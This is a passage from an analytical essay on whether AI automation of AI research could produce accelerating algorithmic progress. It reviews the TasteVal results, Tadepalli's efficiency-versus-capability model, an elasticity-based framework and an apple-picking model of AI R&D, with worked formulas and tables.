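Lifland made the changes in response to early results from an experiment by P-Zero Research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI wrote the code in every run, so the models' own coding ability did not affect their scores. Every run had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

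Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model has twice the expert's taste if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The trend matters more for r than the score. Before December 2025, taste doubled with every 15.7 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Kokotajlo's settings imply a doubling about every 8 points, so the earlier trend would make m about half of what Kokotajlo assumes, and the later one would make it about 1.7 times as high. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the later rate into the AI Futures model with Kokotajlo's other settings, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%.

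This is some of the most direct evidence that capability conversion can rise, but it isn't conclusive. The interval for the recent rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's figure. Models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress often flattens late in a run, so a slightly better result can be equivalent to many hours of computing time.

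The problems also had quick, reliable scoring, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the measured taste of two models fell by roughly half. Because the drop was proportionally similar for both models, it gives more reason to doubt the measured level of taste than the trend.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, and the 88% figure assumes that this skill improves equally fast. AI seems to be weaker at a related task. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. But a model with better taste than the researchers might disagree with them, and the test would count that as an error.

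In November 2026 the AI Futures Project found that its model had predicted progress that was too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given this less than a 4% chance. They infer that each point of capability has recently been increasing AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than before.

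They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In the median simulation, AI can replace all human researchers by February 2027. Extrapolating the recent trend in taste, without any further acceleration from automation, gives a date of July or September 2027. All of the update's authors now think this milestone will likely come in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

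The speedup doesn't show that m is rising, because it includes help with coding as well as judgement. Filtering the simulations can't show it either, since each one keeps m constant within the human range, and the filter can only select simulations with a higher m. If the link between capability and taste is getting stronger, even the filtered forecasts could be too slow.

### Choosing better experiments or thinking of new ones

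There must be a limit to how much a lab can gain by choosing experiments well. Suppose it has 100 possible experiments and can run only one. If their values follow an exponential distribution, the best is worth about 5.2 times the average. A researcher who always picks the best one can't choose any better by getting smarter.

A longer list of candidate ideas helps but, as in Jones's model of recipes, the gains are large only if exceptionally good ideas are common enough. With 10,000 candidates, the best is worth about 9.8 times the average under the same distribution, and about 89 times the average under a Pareto distribution with an index of 2.

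The usual reply is that smarter researchers also think of better experiments. A weak researcher might choose perfectly from a list that leaves out the most important idea. If a more capable AI can add that idea, it expands the list as well as choosing from it more efficiently. This reply seems right in principle, and the AI Futures model depends on something like it. A constant m means that taste keeps doubling as capability grows, which can't continue for long if researchers choose from a fixed list.

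The model combines both effects in T, so it can't show which one is responsible. TasteVal offers some evidence that recent gains come from better search. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Better runs more often combined or modified existing methods, but none of the submissions contained a major component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

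The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to beat a well-tuned combination of old ones, so TasteVal's results don't rule out that AI would expand the set of ideas in a longer project. Combining existing methods can also open up new possibilities, which is the assumption behind the recombinant growth models.

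Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. A lab that could predict results this well would gain little more from choosing better among small experiments like these, and further gains would have to come from new candidate experiments.

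Taste can also go out of date. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research works, separates the number of experiments from how much a researcher learns from each and how well they explore. Researchers learn to explore well partly from past experiments, and those lessons may apply less as the field changes. If AI speeds up research, its taste could also go out of date faster, which would lower m unless new experiments or better reasoning kept that taste current.

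To separate the effect of better choices from that of better ideas, a lab could ask weaker and stronger models to choose from the same list of experiments, then have each model write its own list. If the stronger models' advantage were much larger when they wrote their own lists, and grew with each model generation, that would be evidence that more capable AI enlarges the set of ideas within reach.

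## Tadepalli's model: capability and efficiency as separate requirements

In the standard idea production function, research effort is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. The function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much more capable one.

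The AI Futures model deals with this by giving research taste its own term. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides research into tasks and considers which of them AI can do at all. If AI can't do a task, running more copies of the AI doesn't help, and a person has to do it.

### Research as a set of tasks

Capability in this model is the share of research tasks that AI can do, written here as f. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both improve with A:

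- Capability: f = 1 − A^(−γ)
- AI labour: M = c C A^η

C is the fixed compute that runs the AI researchers, M is their total labour, measured in human researchers, and c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies M by 2^η and the share of tasks that only people can do by 2^(−γ).

These definitions differ from ordinary usage. If a new model writes better code than the last one on the same compute, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, because AI could already write code. Capability rises only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before.

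A lab also has L human researchers. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli assumes that ε is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. If the lab divides the work in the best possible way, its research effort is:

R = [f^(1/ε) M^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−f)^(1/ε) L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

This looks much simpler when ε = 0.5:

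R = 1 / (f²/M + (1−f)²/L)

The formula holds as long as automated tasks get more labour each than human ones. Past that point, people go back to helping with automated tasks, and R is just L + M. With ε = 0.5, research effort compared with a lab that has no AI is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
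| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient without enabling it to do more tasks raises research effort only from 3.6 to 4.0, because the other half still depends on people.

Capability gains alone move a lab down a column. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% triples research effort, but raising it to 99% adds almost nothing more because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Total effort can't exceed 11, the sum of AI labour (10) and human labour (1).

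### Why the smaller return decides

As A grows, both of these limits rise, but not necessarily at the same speed. The limit from human tasks is L(1−f)^(−1/(1−ε)), which grows in proportion to A^(γ/(1−ε)). The limit from total labour is L + M, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. Tadepalli proves that research effort ends up growing at the slower of these two rates. Putting each rate into the idea production function gives an efficiency return and a capability return:

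r_E = λη/β

r_C = λγ/((1−ε)β)

In the long run, r is the smaller of the two, so progress keeps accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff only if both are above 1. Capability conversion is the smaller of η and γ/(1−ε).

For example, let λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, η = 1 and ε = 0.5. The efficiency return is 1.2, so efficiency improves fast enough for an explosion. But if γ is 0.3, the capability return is 0.72, and the growth rate of A eventually falls by 9% each time A doubles, instead of rising by 7%. Raising γ to 0.6 lifts the capability return to 1.44 and r to 1.2, but raising γ further doesn't change r.

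### From task lengths to a capability return

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates f indirectly from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The AI evaluation organisation METR measures these horizons on a suite of mostly software and research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

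Tadepalli then estimates how much research consists of longer tasks by assuming that task lengths have a Pareto tail with index k, so doubling the length multiplies the share of work in longer tasks by 2^(−k). The central estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people.

In the METR tasks that Tadepalli uses, those longer than four hours make up 74% of the total hours. If research had the same mix, AI with a four-hour horizon could do 26% of the work. An eight-hour horizon would raise that to about 70%, and a sixteen-hour horizon to 88%.

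Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to software. The capability return is then:

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1−ε) × g_R)

Here s is the software share, 0.46. The growth rate of the horizon, g_h, is 1.93, and the growth rate of research staff, g_R, is 0.86. Both are continuous annual rates, so research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. With ε at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model, the capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

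The trend in time horizons is one of the firmer inputs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter and growing more slowly. Of these two differences, only slower growth would matter here, and it would have to be much slower. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall to 1 only if the doubling time rose to about 15 months.

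The value of k is less certain. It comes from only 15 tasks, which take between four and 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, which would reduce the capability return to about 1.4. METR also chose these tasks to test AI, and they may not resemble a lab's workload. If real research includes many projects that take months, k could be lower still.

Length may not be a good guide to difficulty either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

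Measuring f directly would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step towards this, but Tadepalli couldn't use its task categories because the company published only overall shares. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

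That is a large increase, but the share still needing people fell only from 99% to 74%. Using this rate of decline instead of the one from time horizons would give a capability return of about 0.96. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's criterion is stricter than succeeding half the time, and the decline may speed up as AI masters more common kinds of work. Even so, it makes the 3.45 estimate look less reliable.

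### An efficiency return close to 1

The efficiency return is the growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Inference efficiency is how little compute it takes to run AI at a given level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers the lab can run on its chips.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimated gain of 3.2-fold a year, based on the prices of openly available models, and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

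The estimated return depends heavily on the choice of source. The price estimate alone would give 1.36, while the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale of training, only 2.6-fold in 11 years, would give 0.1.

The estimated efficiency return also depends on whose staff are counted. Tadepalli uses the growth of leading labs, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate would make the efficiency return more than 4. The price estimate comes from models released by many companies, so it isn't obvious that a few leading labs are the right comparison.

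Dividing one growth rate by another is also the shortcut that greatly overstated the return in computer chess.

### How often both returns exceed 1

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the combinations. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the combinations.

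Tadepalli points out that the data are too noisy to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is usually the bottleneck is more robust.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether a simulation produces an explosion, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. These percentages cover only the model's inputs, so they leave out uncertainty about whether experiments would run short of compute.

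### What capability can do when efficiency is the limit

With the central estimates, r is 1.07. If capability improved twice as fast, the capability return would rise to 6.9 and r would still be 1.07. If η rose by 10% instead, r would be about 1.18, and if β fell by 10%, r would be about 1.19.

More capable AI can therefore raise long-run r only if it also speeds up efficiency gains or makes new ideas easier to find. Both returns depend on β, so an expanding adjacent possible would raise r whichever return is lower.

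Tadepalli defines efficiency broadly, so if AI became better than the best people at choosing experiments, the model would count that as an efficiency gain on a task AI could already do. But the data track the falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which is weak evidence of how valuable superhuman judgement would be. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

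This omission could change the result. If Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2 for smarter models applied here, the efficiency return would be about 2.1. Tadepalli's objection to the standard equation also still partly applies to the calibration, which treats enough adequate work on a task as equivalent to outstanding work. Tadepalli finds this more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole.

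Capability can also have a large effect before the long-run limit applies. While people are the main bottleneck, automating their tasks raises research effort quickly. Suppose the efficiency return is 0.9, the capability return is 2.9, ε is 0.61, and AI labour is already ten times human labour when AI can do 26% of tasks. At that point, r is about 2.5. It falls to 1.15 when AI can do 90% of tasks and to 0.91 at 99%, so progress accelerates through most of the automation of research and then starts to slow.

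Recent acceleration is therefore weak evidence about long-run r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Tadepalli's model could produce the same pattern whether the efficiency return is above or below 1.

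### The assumptions behind the bottleneck

Tadepalli keeps γ and η constant, whereas Cunningham and colleagues let the corresponding quantities change with capability. A constant γ means that AI never takes over every research task. If AI did take them all over, the limit from human tasks would disappear and r would equal the efficiency return. That would raise the share of simulations with an explosion only from 49% to 56%, because the efficiency return is usually the lower one. A change in η would have a much larger effect.

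The assumption that tasks are complements affects only the capability return. No direct estimate of ε exists. If extra output on one task couldn't make up at all for a shortage on another (ε = 0), the capability return would be about 1.35. With the low estimate of k as well, it would fall to about 0.5, and people would become the bottleneck. If tasks were easy to substitute (ε ≥ 1), human tasks would set no lasting limit, and only the efficiency requirement would matter.

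The treatment of compute is a bigger problem. In the model, compute only runs AI researchers, who never need any for experiments.

As a rough correction, giving experiment compute Epoch AI's two-thirds weight raises the estimated growth rate of past effort from 0.86 to about 1.15, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. On fixed chips, capability conversion would also be only a third as large, which lowers r to about 0.27. Tadepalli's simulations account for the faster growth of past effort but not for the weaker effect of AI labour. The correction may be too large, since labs might learn to do more with each experiment.

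Training compute is missing too. A lab can reduce the compute needed to run AI by training a small model for longer or on a larger model's outputs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction achieved this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the measured fall in prices may have come from this, and a lab with a fixed number of chips could repeat it only by taking compute away from its AI researchers. If the efficiency return of 1.07 is just 7% too high, progress would slow instead of accelerating.

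In the equations, every improvement also takes effect immediately, so A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r stays above 1. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, shrinks towards zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when labs can't shorten that time any further.

Finally, the model applies a single β to all research, and every increase in A improves capability and efficiency in fixed proportions. A real lab could move researchers from one to the other. If half of its effort goes to efficiency, moving everyone there would double that effort once, producing a jump in speed but no lasting increase in r. A lasting increase would require efficiency ideas to become easier to find, for example because more capable AI discovered a new family of algorithms that need less compute. Estimating that effect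 would require a separate β for efficiency research and some evidence of how it changes from one generation of AI to the next.

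## The Elasticity Institute's model: returns to capability that change over time

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues, all affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, do not use Tadepalli's constant exponents. They ask how strong the feedback loop is at a given moment, which leaves open whether the loop is getting stronger.

### Elasticities in place of fixed exponents

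An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a lab's progress speeds up by 0.6% when its research effort rises by 1%, the elasticity of progress to effort is 0.6. In the idea production function, this elasticity is λ, and the elasticity of dA/dt to A is 1 − β. Both are constant because the function is a product of powers. In general, an elasticity is the slope of a curve on logarithmic axes, and the slope can differ from point to point.

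To find the strength of a feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. Better algorithms raise AI capability, C, and more capable AI adds to research effort, R, which speeds up progress. Adding the direct effect of A on progress gives the total elasticity of dA/dt to A:

(1 − β) + λ × ε_RC × ε_CA

ε_RC is the response of research effort to capability, and ε_CA is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of A rises with A if the total is above 1. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β turns this into a condition on r:

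r = (λ/β) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The first factor is the research return, and the other two together make up capability conversion. When the condition holds with human labour and compute fixed, Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. Any of the three factors can change, so an r above 1 means that progress is accelerating now but may not keep accelerating.

### What one point of capability has to be worth

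Cunningham and colleagues calculate a research return of 1 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, and they base the figure for research effort on staff and computing power at leading labs, which have each grown about that fast.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on one scale using their results on many benchmarks. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, so each doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which may not hold if the best algorithms need ever larger computers. They define C as e raised to the power of the index, which makes ε_CA 6.5. A different definition of C would change ε_RC and ε_CA but not their product.

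The condition is then 1 × ε_RC × 6.5 > 1, so ε_RC has to be above 0.154. This means one point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which gives an r of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

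This threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of the research return. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the research return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. A fourfold gain would then be enough, giving an r of about 1.2.

### Why fourfold is probably too much

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because it comes from a survey and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026) recalls an early-2025 experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with AI partly explains the error. AI can also save an enormous amount of time on low-value work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as building a tool to visualise a project's task list. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately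 in a survey of technical workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4-fold to twofold from that survey.

To avoid relying on self-reports, Kwa starts from the amount of code written at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that research output is the square root of the product of coding output and other output. Then productivity has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

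This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work: it stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on code, so AI must have sped up coding by far more than eightfold to produce the observed increase. That frees a lot of time for other work.

Code quality matters more. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job and helps less with the most important code, the gain is only about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

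Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the growth in research effort, because effort also includes compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive would make research overall about 1.7 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, although Anthropic hasn't published its method.

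With a research return of 1, the different estimates give:

| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | r if research effort rises equally | r if labour has a weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.7% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 11.7-fold | 15.4% | 1.00 | 0.55 |

These figures are averages over more than a year of progress, so they can hide a recent rise. Whether the response is rising matters as much as its average. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

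### Whether the response is rising

Cunningham and colleagues think the returns to capability are rising over time. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which is hard to dispute, since GPT-2 was of little use to researchers. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

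But a constant response would also make AI more and more useful. If each point of capability raises researchers' productivity by 9%, their productivity doubles about every eight points. The response is rising only if the percentage gain grows from one point to the next.

The laboratory data are consistent with a rising response but do not establish one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

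Suppose these tasks were typical of all research and the agents' work cost nothing. At a success rate of 23%, people would still do 77% of the work, so each researcher would achieve 1.3 times as much as without AI. At 46%, each would achieve 1.85 times as much, which is 43% more than at 23%. At 69%, each would achieve 3.2 times as much, which is 74% more than at 46%. Steady progress in success rates can therefore produce growing percentage gains in research productivity, because each step removes a larger fraction of the work still left to people.

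But the tasks aren't typical, because researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the improvement could partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. Agents were also far more reliable at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to step in at least once.

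The labs also changed how much AI they used. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 a day in October. The elasticity ε_RC is meant to measure the effect of better models with the amount of AI held fixed. If a researcher switches to a better model and also runs four times as much of it, part of the extra output comes from using more AI.

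Anthropic's code output has grown unevenly. It was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's square-root rule, researchers' productivity rose by 52% and then by 17%. The larger increase came in the quarter of Mythos Preview. This looks more like a jump than a steadily rising response, but telling which it is would require knowing the capability gain in each quarter.

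An experiment that changes only the model would be better evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes close. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

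If total research effort rose by as much, the response would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the two models were less than about four index points apart. If labour had a weight of 0.55, they would have to be within about two points. The result may not apply to other research, since a script's running time is unusually easy to measure. METR (2026) has also warned that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the response is rising.

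### More research effort or easier ideas

All of this evidence concerns ε_RC rather than the research return. An agent that monitors a training run or fixes a broken program adds to research effort, but it doesn't necessarily make the next improvement easier to find.

According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI is finding ideas that people would have missed, the adjacent possible may be expanding. But AI may have found ideas that people would have reached a few months later, in which case the gain is in effort.

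Distinguishing the two would require measuring all research effort, including the work of AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI for research, and ask companies to publish it.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Spending on AI also matters because it can limit the response. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a lab that divides a fixed budget between tasks for machines and tasks for people. (The growth models described earlier are by a different economist, Charles Jones.) The tasks are complements, as in Tadepalli's model.

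Benjamin Jones proves that making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by s%, where s is the share of a lab's research budget that goes to machines. This share can't be above 1. It falls as machines get better at the tasks they already do, because the lab can spend less on those tasks and more on the tasks that limit its progress. It rises when machines take over more tasks.

For example, suppose machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The elasticity of progress to machine productivity then changes as follows:

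| Share of tasks machines do | At initial productivity | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

More capable AI usually does more tasks and does them better, so the marginal return to intelligence can rise or fall depending on which happens faster. If a lab moved from the top left of this table to the middle of the second row, its return would rise from 0.33 to 0.59. If AI then kept improving without taking over more tasks, the return would fall.

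If machines do half of the tasks, even making them infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If half of the machines' work needed equipment that AI can't improve, such as telescopes or particle accelerators, the maximum would be 1.44 times. But if AI also took over 90% of the tasks people do now, the maximum would be 225 times.

Benjamin Jones takes 0.5 from a study that estimated how scientists' contributions combine in hundreds of fields. The study examined differences in people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. He also observes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. Software design may have fewer bottlenecks because nearly all of it is thinking, although AI research also needs experiments.

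Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning about spending to break down the response of effort to capability:

ε_RC = q × S

S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and q is how much one index point is worth in extra AI researchers. Existing estimates of q range from 0.15 to 0.3, so a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to the index, is worth between one and two doublings of the number of AI researchers. The top of this range matches the factor of 2 that Davidson and Houlden chose for smarter models.

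With a q of 0.3, ε_RC reaches the 15% threshold when about half of all research spending goes to running AI, but with a q of 0.15, it falls just short even when all spending goes to running AI. The response can therefore rise a lot as labs shift their budgets towards AI researchers, but unless q also rises, r can't exceed a limit somewhere between about 1 and 2. If experiments kept taking half of the budget, r would stay below 1 even with a q of 0.3.

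These bounds are rough because the estimates of q are from 2023 and combine results from different tasks and models, and because the formula assumes that labs divide their budgets optimally. The formula also leaves out the gain from making AI cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues include this gain in an extended model, where it creates another feedback loop that could push the total above 1. They think this loop is currently weak because agents soon run out of improvements when they spend more on a single problem.

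### Growth spurts

AI is unlikely to improve every part of an algorithm equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which r rises above 1 for a while and then falls back.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and that AI can improve only the one that uses 90% of the compute. If this process were the whole of training, r would be 2. The table shows what happens each time the process becomes twice as efficient:

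| Doublings of the process's efficiency | Its share of training compute | Overall efficiency | r for the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 53% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 36% | 6.4 | 0.7 |

Improvements to the process get faster for a little over three doublings and then slow down, because each doubling saves less compute overall than the last and so does less to produce a better AI. Overall efficiency stops accelerating sooner, during the second doubling if β is 0.5. It can't rise more than tenfold unless the other process also improves.

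A component can also have little room to improve. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, can't use more than 100% of the chip's capacity. If they already use 50%, their efficiency can at most double. Even an AI that is extremely good at optimising kernels could exhaust the remaining gains within months.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making existing models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. OpenAI's figures only partly fit this expectation, because its agents succeeded least often on code for running models. But those figures measure completed tasks, and one successful optimisation could make up for many failed attempts if the failures are easy to spot.

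Progress could also be narrow in its results, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Those could accelerate while broader abilities, such as learning quickly in unfamiliar situations, improve slowly for lack of suitable data. The condition for broad capability to accelerate therefore has an extra term, the "superelasticity", which measures how capability's response to algorithmic efficiency changes as efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it near zero for capability in general, because the Epoch index has risen by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of training compute, but it could be negative for broad abilities.

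Narrow progress could still spread to other tasks. For example, an AI built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far less data and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help with many tasks outside AI research, and it could give researchers a new family of algorithms to improve after the old components reached their ceilings.

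## The apple-picking model: what each new AI generation can reach

A growth spurt ends when the component that AI is improving has little room left for improvement. Progress can also stall earlier, when the remaining improvements are too hard for the AI to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an AI to a cheap, fast apple-picking robot that can only reach the low branches. Once it has cleared them, running it for longer or buying a second one achieves almost nothing. The lab then has to go back to human researchers or wait for a more capable AI.

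### One jump per generation

Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. People can reach the whole tree, from height 0 to height 1, while agents can only reach up to height z. With some symbols changed, the share of apples still on the tree is:

F(z) e^(−p_A x_A − p_H x_H) + (1 − F(z)) e^(−p_H x_H)

F(z) is the share of apples that grew within the agents' reach. The lab spends x_A on agents, which find apples at rate p_A, and x_H on people, who find them at rate p_H. The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

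Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with p_A = 1 and p_H = 0.1 per million dollars:

| Spending | Apples left if the lab uses only agents | Apples left if it uses only people |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 75% | 90% |
| $2 million | 65% | 82% |
| $5 million | 60% | 61% |
| $10 million | 60% | 37% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people catch up at about $5 million of spending, and doubling the spending on agents after that adds almost no progress. The lab does best if it spends the first $1.8 million on agents and the rest on people. At $1.8 million, the agents have picked five-sixths of the low apples, and an extra dollar buys the same progress from agents or people.

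Each million dollars spent on people removes about 10% of the remaining apples, whether or not agents have worked on the tree. A new generation of AI therefore raises A once, and progress then returns to its old pace. An increase in δ would have a larger effect because it would speed up all later research. Cunningham and Shetty expect the overall trend to look smooth anyway, partly because companies release new models often.

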